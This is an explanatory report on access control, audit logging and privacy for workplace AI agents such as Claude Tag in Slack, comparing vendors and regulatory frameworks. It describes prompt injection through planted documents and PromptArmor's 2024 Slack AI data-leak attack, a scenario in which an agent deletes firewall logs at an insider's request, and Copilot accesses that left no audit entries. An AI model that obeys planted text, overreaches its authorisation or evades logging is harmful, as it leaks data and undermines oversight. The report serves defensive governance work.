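| Main weakness | The log may not separate the agent's work from the person's | The connected system does not check who asked |

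Guidance on agents generally favours giving each agent its own identity. IMDA recommends that this identity be unique and tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and that the company issue and track these identities centrally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the company should refuse access to any agent missing from its register, and regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

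### One request, from question to answer

Anthropic explains how agent identity works with an example. Someone in a channel asks Claude to chart last week's signups, and the numbers are in a data warehouse, a database used for analysis.

1. Claude Tag opens a session in the thread and starts a sandbox. The sandbox contains none of the passwords or keys that the administrator has set up.
2. Claude writes a query and sends it towards the warehouse. The query first reaches Agent Proxy, a checkpoint for network traffic between the sandbox and everything outside.
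3. Agent Proxy checks the destination against the rules for connected tools, a list of permitted domains and the sandbox's general network setting. If none of them allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request and Claude names the blocked address in the thread.
4. If the request may proceed, Agent Proxy takes the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it.
5. The warehouse recognises Claude's service account, checks what that account may read and returns the data. Claude posts the chart.

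The key never enters the sandbox, so an attacker who hides instructions in a document cannot make Claude reveal the key, but could still try to make Claude misuse the access it provides. The proxy also doesn't handle every request. GitHub requests go through a separate proxy, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside these rules.

The administrator decides which credential the proxy attaches. Claude Tag groups credentials, code repositories and instructions into bundles, which an administrator can apply to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. If a channel and its workspace both have a credential for the warehouse, Claude uses the channel's. But Anthropic adds up the repository grants from every level, so an administrator cannot narrow a channel's access to code by giving it a smaller bundle, and has to keep the workspace's baseline small.

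The account behind the credential matters just as much. In July 2026, Tenable reported that for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reused the login of the administrator who had connected it. If the login was for an everyday account, everyone in the channel could reach that administrator's files through Claude. Anthropic warns administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude instead.

At no point in these five steps does anyone check whether the person asking may use the warehouse. Anthropic chose this design deliberately.

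### The repository that a member cannot open

If the administrator has granted Jordan's channel access to a code repository, a store of a program's source code, a member who has no access of their own can ask Claude to read it and explain what it contains. Anthropic, which gives this example itself, calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step for agents that work on their own and serve a whole team.

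Security engineers call a similar pattern the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that acts for others and has more authority than some of them. It is confused when someone with little authority gets it to do something they could not do themselves. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

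The insider exploits a permission that the company gave the agent for another purpose. In the repository case, however, the administrator of the launch channel may have wanted everyone there to be able to ask about the code, in which case Claude is doing what the company authorised. The problem arises if the administrator attached the repository for the engineers without thinking about the marketers in the channel or people who would join later.

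*Claude Tag* (Dern, 2026) gives an invented example of this and concludes that "A Slack invite is now an access grant." Dern works in marketing at Oasis, a security vendor that sells software for managing agents' access. In the example, a company adds a marketer to a private channel for a launch. Through Claude, the marketer can get signup figures from a warehouse she has no account for, and could read the payment service's source code, including any access keys that engineers have left in it. After the launch, the channel goes quiet but keeps its access.

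Tenable disagrees, writing that an invitation gives the new member no new permissions because the administrator's bundle alone determines what Claude can access. This is true of permissions in the warehouse itself, where the marketer still has no account, but she can now get the figures that the warehouse's access list was supposed to keep from her. Anthropic's documentation supports Dern on public channels, warning that a bundle attached to one "grants its access to anyone who joins". Tenable also advises companies to review bundles and channel membership together, so the two vendors' practical advice is similar.

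Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic replied about two hours later, clarifying the access model, and said on 2 July that it had passed Tenable's feedback on the set-up process and documentation to the product team. Neither company described a fault that needed a patch.

IMDA's framework doesn't settle whether the marketer may use the agent to get data she couldn't open herself. Its rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have, "such as accessing data outside the human's permissions". In Claude Tag, the administrator sets the agent's permissions and the marketer only uses them. If the administrator is allowed to open the repository, the company has followed the wording of the rule, even though the marketer obtains data outside her own permissions. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't easily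 handle agents that act for several people with different permissions.

### Three ways to close the gap

Anthropic says administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may access. Under that limit, if one of Jordan's 18 colleagues isn't allowed to open the repository, Claude can't open it in that channel either, so no member can use Claude to get around the limits on their own account. But a single junior member or contractor can then make the agent much less useful to everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice about generous access. Each invitation can also change who the least-privileged member is, so someone has to check again whenever the membership changes.

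A company can instead restrict who may give Claude instructions. By default, anyone in the channel can. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the company can require a role that includes this permission, but Anthropic notes that every built-in role includes it. The restriction therefore excludes only people without a connected company account and people whose roles are all custom ones that omit the permission. If an administrator turns the setting on without creating such roles, ordinary employees with connected accounts can still instruct Claude.

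When an excluded colleague replies in someone else's thread, Claude can read the reply as context but does not act on it as a request. The colleague can still read whatever Claude posts there. The restriction controls who directs the agent, so a company that wants to keep the code confidential also has to control who is in the channel.

By default, Claude doesn't respond in a channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor. An administrator can choose a middle setting in which the channel loses everything it inherited from the workspace and keeps only the access attached to it directly. Guests can then ask Claude to use that access, so an administrator should check what is attached before choosing this setting.

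The most direct remedy is to check the user as well as the channel. In June 2026 Anthropic announced plans for an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. It also planned one-off approvals, so that a user could permit a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The agencies similarly recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions. As of December, however, Anthropic still told users that Claude could summarise a document in a channel even if their own account could not open it.

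Checking the requester's permissions would stop the marketer from asking about the code, but not from reading the answer Claude posts in the channel when an engineer asks. To prevent that, the system would have to check everyone in the channel, which would again limit Claude to what the least-privileged member can access. When a routine starts at night, there is no requester to check, so the company would have to decide whose permissions count.

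Until such checks exist, controlling access depends largely on the choice of channel. Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels, where membership is easier to control. This is sensible, though fewer colleagues can notice a mistake there. A company can also grant access by channel name, for instance by giving every channel whose name starts with "inc-" the tools for handling incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change what Claude can do in it, so Anthropic advises against attaching powerful credentials to broad name patterns.

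### When several people share the authority

An investigator can know what Claude is allowed to do in a channel without knowing who told it to act. Suppose Jordan asks for a list of open tasks, Sam adds the vendor quotes, and a third colleague writes "change of plan, send them the new delivery date". Claude then emails the wrong supplier. The supplier's copy shows Claude's account as the sender, while the thread shows that three people each gave part of the instruction.

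The change of speaker does not affect Claude's permissions, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. The administrator authorised the email account, Jordan started the session, the third colleague gave the last instruction, and Claude chose the recipient. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag has no log that lists every task with the person who asked for it, so an investigator has to work back from the action to the thread.

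A team can make this easier by giving each thread one owner. An instruction from anyone else to contact outsiders or change data would count only after the owner confirms it in the thread. Claude Tag does not enforce this rule, but the thread would at least show who made the decision.

#### Routines without an author

A routine separates the work from its creator even further. Under the December rules, a channel's routine no longer stops when its creator leaves the channel. It also continues if the company removes the creator from its Claude organisation or deactivates their Slack account.

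This makes sense because if Jordan sets up the team's daily summary and then moves to another department, the team still needs it. But the routine may now be using access that no current employee has thought about. Claude's administration page shows an investigator who created the routine, but not who is responsible for it today. Claude also sends notices of completion or failure to the creator, who may no longer be there to read them.

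With personal accounts, by contrast, responsibility is clear, but work that others depend on can stop when an employee leaves. A routine that someone sets up in a DM with Claude belongs to their account and stops when the company removes them from its Claude organisation. Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, also belong to one person, and Anthropic notes that their actions appear under that person's name. IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a person or department, which suggests that a company could give every team routine a current owner and an end date that the owner can extend.

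#### Personal accounts in a shared thread

Claude Tag has also begun to mix the two access models. In July, Anthropic limited personal connectors, which are tools people link to their own Claude accounts, to DMs. By December, Claude could also use them in channels. If Jordan asks Claude in a channel to find him a free half-hour on Thursday, Claude asks him, in a prompt only he can see, whether it may use his calendar. He can refuse, allow it, or allow it but review each result before Claude posts it.

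If Sam asks the same question in the thread, Claude may offer to use Sam's calendar, but never Jordan's. Routines and work that Claude starts on its own cannot use personal connectors either. Anthropic is firm that other people's requests cannot use Jordan's connectors. It is less firm about whether their messages could influence work Jordan has approved, saying only that Claude "is designed" to treat them as information. This second protection depends on the model's judgement and could fail.

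Personal connectors improve tracing in some ways. Jordan asked for the work, approved the use of his account and appears in the connected system's records. But he can save his approval for future tasks, and Claude then stops asking when he tags it, so a record from December may depend on an approval he saved in October. Only Jordan can open the detailed session, so his colleagues can see the result but can't check how Claude reached it.

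The result can also reveal more than Jordan intended. Unless he reviews every result, Claude looks for sensitive content, such as salaries or unannounced plans, and holds it for his approval. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee". The check does not cover whether the others in the channel are allowed to see the information. Administrators cannot switch off personal connectors in channels for the whole organisation, but they can manage individual connectors on any plan and require a review of every result on the Enterprise plan.

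With personal connectors, one thread can contain some actions under Claude's identity and others under Jordan's. IMDA recommends recording, for each action, whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person. Without that record, an investigator could blame the channel's administrator for access that Jordan supplied, or the other way round.

### When agents pass work to other agents

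Authority becomes harder to follow when one agent hands part of a task to another. Jordan might ask Claude to prepare the launch, Claude might ask a research agent to compare suppliers, and that agent might use another company's tool. In a delegation chain like this, the tool may receive a valid credential but no information showing that Jordan started the work or what he wanted.

If the research agent has wider access than Claude, Claude could obtain information through it that the launch channel should not have. This is the same as the repository problem, except that an agent takes the marketer's place. The agencies warn of another risk, that an attacker who takes over one agent can affect another agent that fully trusts it.

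Outdated permissions are more dangerous in long tasks, because an agent that works for three days has much more time to act on them than one that finishes in six minutes. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support system grants a scheduling tool broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who later takes over the tool can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

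The agencies therefore want the system to check identity and permission at each request. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, and would let them delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and a record of the chain behind it. IMDA similarly says that an agent's authority should generally be limited to a task, a session or a period, and that the agent should not be able to transfer it. In the launch example, the research agent would get permission to read three suppliers' price lists until Friday, with a record that the permission came from Claude, working on Jordan's request.

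Companies may struggle to apply this to products they buy, such as xAI's Grok Bot, which has no setting to prevent handovers between Bots. They can still limit what each agent may access, so that a handover provides little extra access.

### What NIST proposes and leaves open

Booth and colleagues propose to test whether companies can solve these problems with existing identity standards. Their planned project has five areas of interest:

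- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people;
- controlling what each agent may do;
- linking agents to specific users, so that someone remains accountable when a person delegates access;
- connecting each action to the agent that took it;
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that a system can take their origin into account before it allows an action.

The paper lists standards that could form part of the solution. OAuth can give an agent a token with limited rights, and OpenID Connect, which builds on it, can carry information about who logged in and what they consented to. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. Next Generation Access Control bases access decisions on attributes of the user and the data, and supports delegation.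 Several of these standards are already widely used.

Together, they might let the warehouse verify that a request came from Claude, acting for Jordan, with permission to read signup figures for one hour. But a token that names one person does not suit a thread in which Sam has changed the task, or an investigation that Claude began unprompted. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority in "on behalf of" cases, but leave the answer to later work.

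They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. If an administrator grants only what the plan requires, Claude may be blocked halfway through a three-day task, but granting everything it might need creates the broad access that the agencies warn against. Temporary grants could help, but if a person has to approve each one, the work stops until they answer.

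Proof of authorisation is another open question. Booth and colleagues want non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the person who authorised an action cannot credibly deny it later. They ask how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation in this way, and how to keep the records safe from tampering. A message from Jordan saying "go ahead" may not be enough. If Claude had proposed two emails, the record would have to show which one Jordan approved, and that Claude did not change the text or the recipient afterwards.

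The project would begin with agents inside companies, including those that help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars and writing policy documents. Claude in the launch channel fits that description. The initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project would not at first cover an unknown agent that answers Claude's email on a supplier's behalf.

NIST eventually aims to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), reports that by November 2026 the centre had published a summary of the comments it received and opened its online resource hub. It was still taking feedback on a rolling basis.

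## Keeping a record that can be audited

An administrator's settings show what Claude may do in a channel. To judge something it actually did, an auditor needs a record of the work. Take Claude's email to the wrong supplier, for which three colleagues had each given part of the instruction. Suppose someone from outside the team has to find out three weeks later why it happened. She has to establish:

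- who asked for the work;
- who changed the request along the way;
- what Claude read before it acted;
- what it did, in which systems and in what order;
- which permissions it used, as they stood that day;
- what it remembered from earlier work, and what new notes it saved.

An administrator may have changed the channel's access since then, so today's settings may not show what the permissions were at the time. A company can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of the settings whenever someone changes them.

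### Four records of the same work

She will have to look for the answers in four records, which different organisations hold.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The deployer, in Slack or Teams | Who wrote what in the thread, and how the agent replied | What the agent read and did between replies |
| Transcript | The provider | Requests, replies, and tool calls with their results | Access the agent had but did not use |
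| Provider's event log | The provider | Administrative changes and, in some products, network requests or agent runs | Most of the content of the work |
| Logs of connected systems | The deployer or its other suppliers | Each action under the agent's account | Who asked for the action, and why |

An audit would naturally start with the Slack thread, but people can edit or delete their messages there. The transcript is harder to change. If Sam deletes his request from Slack after Claude has read it, Anthropic's copy of the transcript still contains it.

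Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an interface through which a company's software can fetch Anthropic's event log. The log mostly covers administration. A typical entry shows that a named user created a chat at a certain time from a certain internet address, but the company has to fetch the chat itself separately. Anthropic captures these events only while the interface is switched on, so a company that turns it on after an incident cannot recover earlier events.

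Logs from connected systems provide a check on the agent and its maker. For example, a mail server logs an outgoing message even if Claude doesn't mention it in the thread. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs.

### What an investigator can find in Claude Tag

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026, it told customers that administrators would have a log of all of Claude's work and who requested it. In its December documentation, Anthropic writes, "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." It does not explain the difference. The launch post may have loosely described several records as one log, or the product may have changed. A company that approved Claude Tag because of the June statement should review that decision.

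The Activity page is the closest thing to a central log. Only Owners, the top administrators of a company's Claude organisation, can open it. It has tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events, where Owners can see which routines exist, who created each one and which notes Claude has saved.

The network events need the most caution because Anthropic calls their export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without leaving an entry. An entry is evidence that Claude contacted a service, but the export can't prove that Claude didn't, which is what a company usually wants to show after a suspected leak.

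The service accounts provide a more reliable trail. Because the company creates these accounts, its security team can monitor them with the tools it already uses for other accounts. Code changes are the easiest to trace, since each commit or pull request by Claude links to the Slack thread it came from. For an email or a database query, the investigator may have to match the action to a thread by its time and content.

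Transcripts fill many of the remaining gaps. They can show, for example, which document Claude opened before it wrote to the supplier. But the audit documentation lists only one way for an administrator to read them, the Compliance API on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic also sells Claude Tag on its cheaper Team plan, where customers have to rely on the thread, the Activity page and their own systems' logs.

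For an Enterprise customer, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* makes it possible to work out how the investigation of the wrong email would go:

1. The mail system's log shows the recipient, the time and Claude's service account.
2. The investigator asks the API for a list of Claude Tag sessions. She cannot simply search for Jordan's, because the filter for users leaves out sessions that belong to an agent, which include those that start with a mention in Slack. She has to fetch the whole list and look at the field that names the person who started each session. This field is sometimes empty.
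3. She opens the transcript and raises its size limits. By default, the API cuts every tool input and every text result to 10,000 bytes, or about 1,600 words. A supplier contract could easily be longer, and the sentence that misled Claude might come after the cut. On request, the limit rises to about a hundred times as much.
4. She checks the sender of each message. The transcript identifies the person when Anthropic can attribute the message, which should reveal who wrote "change of plan". Where the sender is missing, she has to compare the text with the Slack thread.
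5. She compares the email in the transcript with the copy in the mail system.

She can answer most of her questions this way, but it is slow. The transcript omits images and the model's "thinking", the text it writes for itself before answering. If a supplier's name appeared only in a screenshot, she would have to find the original image.

Long-running work makes the search harder because the API can filter sessions by start date but not by last activity, so an email from Thursday may belong to a session that started weeks earlier. When Claude follows a whole channel, it also replaces its channel-level session after about an hour of quiet or after about a day. Five days of unprompted work could therefore leave five or more transcripts, and work that Claude splits off into a separate session adds another.

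### Retention and deletion

By default, Anthropic keeps Claude Tag transcripts until someone takes an action that deletes them. An earlier version of Anthropic's page said there was no automatic retention period during the beta. Anthropic has since added a setting for Enterprise customers that lets an Owner have sessions deleted automatically after 30 to 36,500 days (about 100 years) without activity.

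The setting applies to the whole organisation, and an Owner can't exempt a channel or a person. If the legal department needs its transcripts for three years, everyone else's stay for three years too. The system doesn't notify people when it deletes a session, and nobody can recover it afterwards.

The clock measures how long a session has been inactive. A new message that reaches Claude counts as activity, but opening the session to read it does not. If Claude starts a separate session for part of a task, only activity in that session counts for it. The system can therefore delete the research behind a project while the main thread is still in daily use.

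The retention setting does not cover Claude's memory. If Claude notes in January that a supplier prefers delivery in June, and the system deletes the session in April, the note can still influence Claude's work after the transcript showing its source is gone. A company that sets a short retention period should therefore review the memory files before the related sessions expire.

Anthropic's audit log also leaves out several kinds of deletion:

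| Action | Effect on transcripts | Does Anthropic's audit log record it? |
|---|---|---|
| An Owner disconnects the Slack workspace | Deletes the workspace's transcripts | Yes |
| An Owner removes a channel from Claude Tag | Deletes the channel's transcripts | Yes |
| Someone deletes the channel in Slack | Deletes the channel's transcripts | No |
| Someone uninstalls the app from the workspace in Slack | Deletes the workspace's transcripts | No |
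| The retention setting removes an inactive session | Deletes that session's transcript | No |

An investigator who finds no transcript may be unable to tell whether it expired on schedule or whether someone deleted the channel to hide it. Slack's audit logs may help identify a deletion, if the company's plan includes them. It is safer to copy transcripts regularly to storage the company controls. Anthropic advises customers to export any transcript they must keep before they remove a channel or disconnect a workspace.

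Deleting too little can also be a problem. If Jordan pastes a customer's medical details into a thread, no setting lets an Owner delete just that transcript. The company would have to either delete all of the channel's data or ask Anthropic to delete the transcript. Anthropic stores direct messages the same way and keeps their transcripts even if the employee disconnects from Claude in Slack.

### How other vendors' logs compare

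OpenAI offers a more detailed event log for its workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), which describes the product as of 29 April, the log includes:

- the creation, completion or failure of each run;
- the messages the agent wrote;
- each request to a connected app, and its completion;
- changes to the schedules and events that start the agent;
- each time the agent reads, writes or deletes a memory.

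The memory entries are especially useful because, in the supplier example, they could show that the agent read a particular note before it sent the email. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of events within 30 minutes, in files it describes as immutable. Enterprise customers can also fetch a trace of every run and a history of changes to each agent.

OpenAI's agents have a similar attribution problem in Slack. They generally use a shared connection there because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. The connected system's log then shows only the shared account.

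Each audit record for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, identifies the user and the time, and can list every file, email or message Copilot used, with its sensitivity label and whether Copilot read or changed it. The record can also include the version of the agent and the model. It contains identifiers for the request and the answer but not their text, so an investigator has to retrieve the text from elsewhere. Microsoft charges separately for audit logs of AI applications from other companies.

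*Governance and trust*, Slack's guide for developers who build Slack agents, recommends logging which channels an agent accessed, what it did, who triggered the request and which model it used. The investigator could have answered several questions from a single log with those four fields.

#### When the log was wrong

A detailed log can still be incomplete. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that users could cause this deliberately by how they worded a request, and that it could also happen by accident. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving a record in the log.

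Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told the researcher that a full fix would be out on 17 August. According to Pistachio, Microsoft also said it had no plans to inform customers, and another security company's technology chief had reported the same problem about a year earlier. *AI assistant*, a heise online news report, also found that Microsoft fixed the flaw without telling those affected. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* confirms that the audit records now contain the file details that were missing. The fix does not fill in earlier entries that Copilot never made, so a company cannot treat a missing entry from that period as proof that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

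The security company Datadog found another gap soon afterwards, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft had documented as logged but that left no log entry when tested in August 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations and published the new version without leaving an audit record.

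Microsoft fixed all four by October, and Datadog confirmed the repair. In November, Datadog found that two of them had again stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog was still observing it when it published its report that month. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits when customers worry about logs, but its method is simple enough for any company to copy. Datadog created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log for each change. A company that uses Claude Tag could do the same every few months. An administrator would ask Claude to open a harmless test file, then look for the event in all four records.

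### What the law and the frameworks require

From December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not explicitly require a workplace agent's log to name everyone who redirected a task.

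Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different rule. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. With Claude Tag, Anthropic stores the transcript and the deployer's Owner decides when it expires, so both companies have some control over it. If the head of Jordan's department uses Claude to score staff every Friday, his employer could have the provider's duties as well as its own, and a 30-day retention period would then be hard to defend.

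Default settings can also fall just short of the six-month minimum. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, depending on the customer's licence. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so a company with a high-risk use would have to extend the period slightly.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any level of risk but leaves more decisions to the organisation. Under one of its controls, an organisation decides during which phases of an AI system's life to keep event logs, including at least the period when the system is in use. The standard sets no minimum retention period, so a company could choose to keep logs only briefly and still follow its own policy.

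IMDA made logging a core component of an agent in version 1.5 of its framework, alongside the model, tools and memory. It wants the log to cover actions, decisions and interactions across the other components, and a clear record of when a person delegates authority to an agent. A company that buys its agent should ask the vendor whether it logs tool calls and access history. If the vendor doesn't log them, IMDA suggests choosing another product or restricting the agent's access to sensitive data. Administrators on Claude Tag's Team plan cannot fetch the transcripts, so this advice gives those customers a good reason to keep personnel files out of the agent's reach.

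Even a company willing to keep an auditable record may struggle to do so, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. In their example, several agents approve payments or update records together, and one result is wrong. One agent planned the work, another retrieved the information and a third made the change. Each kept its own log, so it is hard to tell where the error began. The agencies therefore recommend a unified audit log of everything that agents pass to one another, and entries on tool use that a person can read.

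The agencies also warn that an agent's long chains of reasoning and the documents it reads produce very large logs with much repetition. They recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but they do not specify which information is critical. A reasonable test is whether the auditor's six questions can still be answered without it. For example, a company could store one copy of a contract that Claude read 40 times, as long as each log entry shows which version Claude saw.

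### Stricter rules for financial firms

Financial regulators have required complete records of workplace messages for decades, and their rules are among the strictest available precedents for governing agents. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep them easy to access for the first two. EU rules require investment firms to keep messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

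The SEC also regulates how firms store electronic records. A broker must either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original after any change. The trail must include the time of each change or deletion and, where applicable, the person who made it. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to keep messages in which staff discussed business on personal devices.

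A broker using Claude Tag would be wise to treat any message Claude posts about a client's trade in a private channel as a business communication. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a tool result that only Claude has read, so a cautious firm would keep the transcript as well. The firm could not rely on Anthropic's storage alone, because deleting a Slack channel also deletes its transcripts and leaves no entry in Anthropic's audit log.

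FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make results difficult to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The report created no new record-keeping duty.

Few other companies need to store every message for years, and doing so would intrude on their employees' privacy. But any company could adopt the rule that every deletion must leave a record.

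### Showing that nobody changed the log

An auditor also has to know whether anyone altered the records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prevent some tampering by denying high-risk agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. These measures restrict the agent, but an administrator or the provider could still change an entry.

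A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a simple version, the fingerprint of each new entry also depends on the one before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, the bars join the two, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider must hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. For example, the company's external auditor could receive one every evening.

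Larger systems usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree, which makes checking faster. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying only about 20 fingerprints. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

Anthropic already offers a log of this type for a different purpose. Its *Access Transparency* describes a record of each time an Anthropic employee views a customer's content. The log, still in beta, is signed and append-only, so Anthropic can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection. Customers can check the proofs on their own computers. The log covers content sent through Anthropic's programming interface and some uses of Claude Code, but not Claude Tag. Anthropic could in principle use the same method to record what Claude does in a customer's channels.

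Until it does, a company can export its transcripts every day, calculate their fingerprints and deposit these with someone outside the IT department. The same would work for OpenAI's log files. OpenAI calls them immutable, but its security overview mentions no proofs that a customer could check independently.

Tamper evidence protects only what the system has logged. Some files never had entries in Copilot's 2025 log. If that log had been tamper-evident, every proof would still have succeeded, because nobody had altered it.

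### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

Even with every message and tool call, the investigator may not learn why Claude sent the delivery date to the wrong supplier. The transcript might show that Claude read a contract with one supplier and a price list from another, then sent the date to the second. She can establish what information Claude had and rule out some causes, such as a hidden instruction in the contract. But the misunderstanding happened inside the model, between logged steps, so the transcript doesn't record it.

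The investigator could try to repeat the task, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when the request looks identical. Models generate text partly at random, and the surrounding messages and data may have changed. The provider may also have replaced the model. If Claude picks the right supplier the second time, she still doesn't know what went wrong the first time.

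The agencies want organisations to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions. Claude Tag's transcripts leave out the thinking text that might help with this, though it is uncertain how faithfully such text reflects what the model did. The agencies also recommend that agents cite sources for the key parts of an answer. If Claude had to name the document it took the supplier's address from, the investigator could at least check whether the address was there.

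A company can also ask an agent to explain its actions as it takes them. Dayos, the Singapore software company whose agent handles routine IT requests, stores a chain of reasoning for each automated action, showing how the agent classified the request and how confident it was. According to IMDA, a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. The agent writes these explanations itself, so they may be wrong, but a reviewer can compare them with the original request and the result. All of these actions are reversible, so Dayos can correct a mistake without knowing why the agent made it.

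## Protecting private conversations

If Claude emails the wrong supplier, an investigator has to read what Claude read to find out why, and that may include messages colleagues wrote for a very small group. Suppose Jordan tells a private channel of three people that he will be in hospital during launch week, and asks Claude to pass his tasks to Sam. Claude needs that information to do the work, but anyone who later opens the transcript to check the supplier email will also read about the unrelated hospital stay.

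The company cannot properly supervise the agent if it never opens such transcripts, but a private channel offers little privacy if managers can open them whenever they like. Even without an investigation, Claude might repeat Jordan's news elsewhere.

### What Claude can carry out of a channel

Anthropic divides Claude Tag's memory by place, with different rules for a channel's own notes and for those the whole workspace shares.

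| Where Claude is working | Notes it reads | Notes it can add to |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | The channel's and the workspace's | Both |
| Private channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's only |
| Channel with a guest, under the middle guest setting | The channel's only | The channel's only |
| One-to-one DM | Separate notes for that conversation | The same separate notes |

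Notes can therefore pass from public channels into private ones, but not back. Computer security has used a similar rule since the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a model for military systems that let a program handling secrets read unclassified files but not write to them. If Claude notes in a private channel that Sam is covering for Jordan while Jordan is in the hospital, a colleague in another channel cannot get that note from Claude's memory. Claude's workspace search also leaves out private channels, and Anthropic does not let Claude add itself to one.

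A one-to-one DM normally runs on the employee's own accounts, but it still belongs partly to the employer. Anthropic stores the notes with the company's Slack workspace, so they remain there even if the employee disconnects their Claude account from Slack.

These boundaries are weakest when a private channel becomes public. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, in July 2026 a private channel's notes did not carry over if the team made it public. By December, they did, and Claude kept reading them. If Jordan's team opens its channel to the whole company after the launch, anyone who joins can ask Claude what it remembers and may learn about the hospital stay. Slack also shows newcomers the old messages, but Jordan may have deleted his message without thinking of the note. Before making a channel public, someone should ask Claude to list its notes and remove any that outsiders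 shouldn't read.

Claude could also repeat a message after its author has deleted it from Slack. It can look through past sessions in a channel and read their transcripts, which keep deleted messages.

The memory rules cover only notes. While working in a private channel, Claude may write to a document or ticket that many other people can open, and a careless summary there would reveal as much as a shared note. A session can also post in public channels that Claude belongs to, for example when someone asks for a summary in #announcements. Anthropic adds a line under such a post naming whoever last addressed Claude in the thread or, if the request came from a DM, whoever approved the post. This helps trace a leak after it happens.

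Personal connectors have created another way for private information to reach a channel. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents" because Claude used no personal accounts there. Now Jordan can let Claude use his calendar for a task in a channel, and an unreviewed answer might tell everyone there why he is away on Thursday. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, an Owner can either require employees to review every result or remove their option to do so.

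Keeping Claude out is the safest choice for the most sensitive channels. An administrator can, for instance, block it from every channel whose name contains "-confidential-". Anthropic warns that such a block is unreliable in some set-ups of Enterprise Grid, Slack's largest plan, where customers need further controls in each channel.

### Documented leaks in other assistants

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a public Slack channel could influence what Slack's AI assistant told someone in a private one. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the assistant treats text it reads as an instruction. Private data could have leaked if the person clicked a misleading link in the assistant's answer.

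The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August, and Slack replied on 19 August that it saw insufficient evidence of a vulnerability. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack deployed a patch the same day and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data (Slack, 2024).

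The Slack case matters for Claude Tag because Claude reads workspace notes and public messages while working in private channels. The memory rule stops private notes from getting out, but Claude still reads text that almost any employee could have written.

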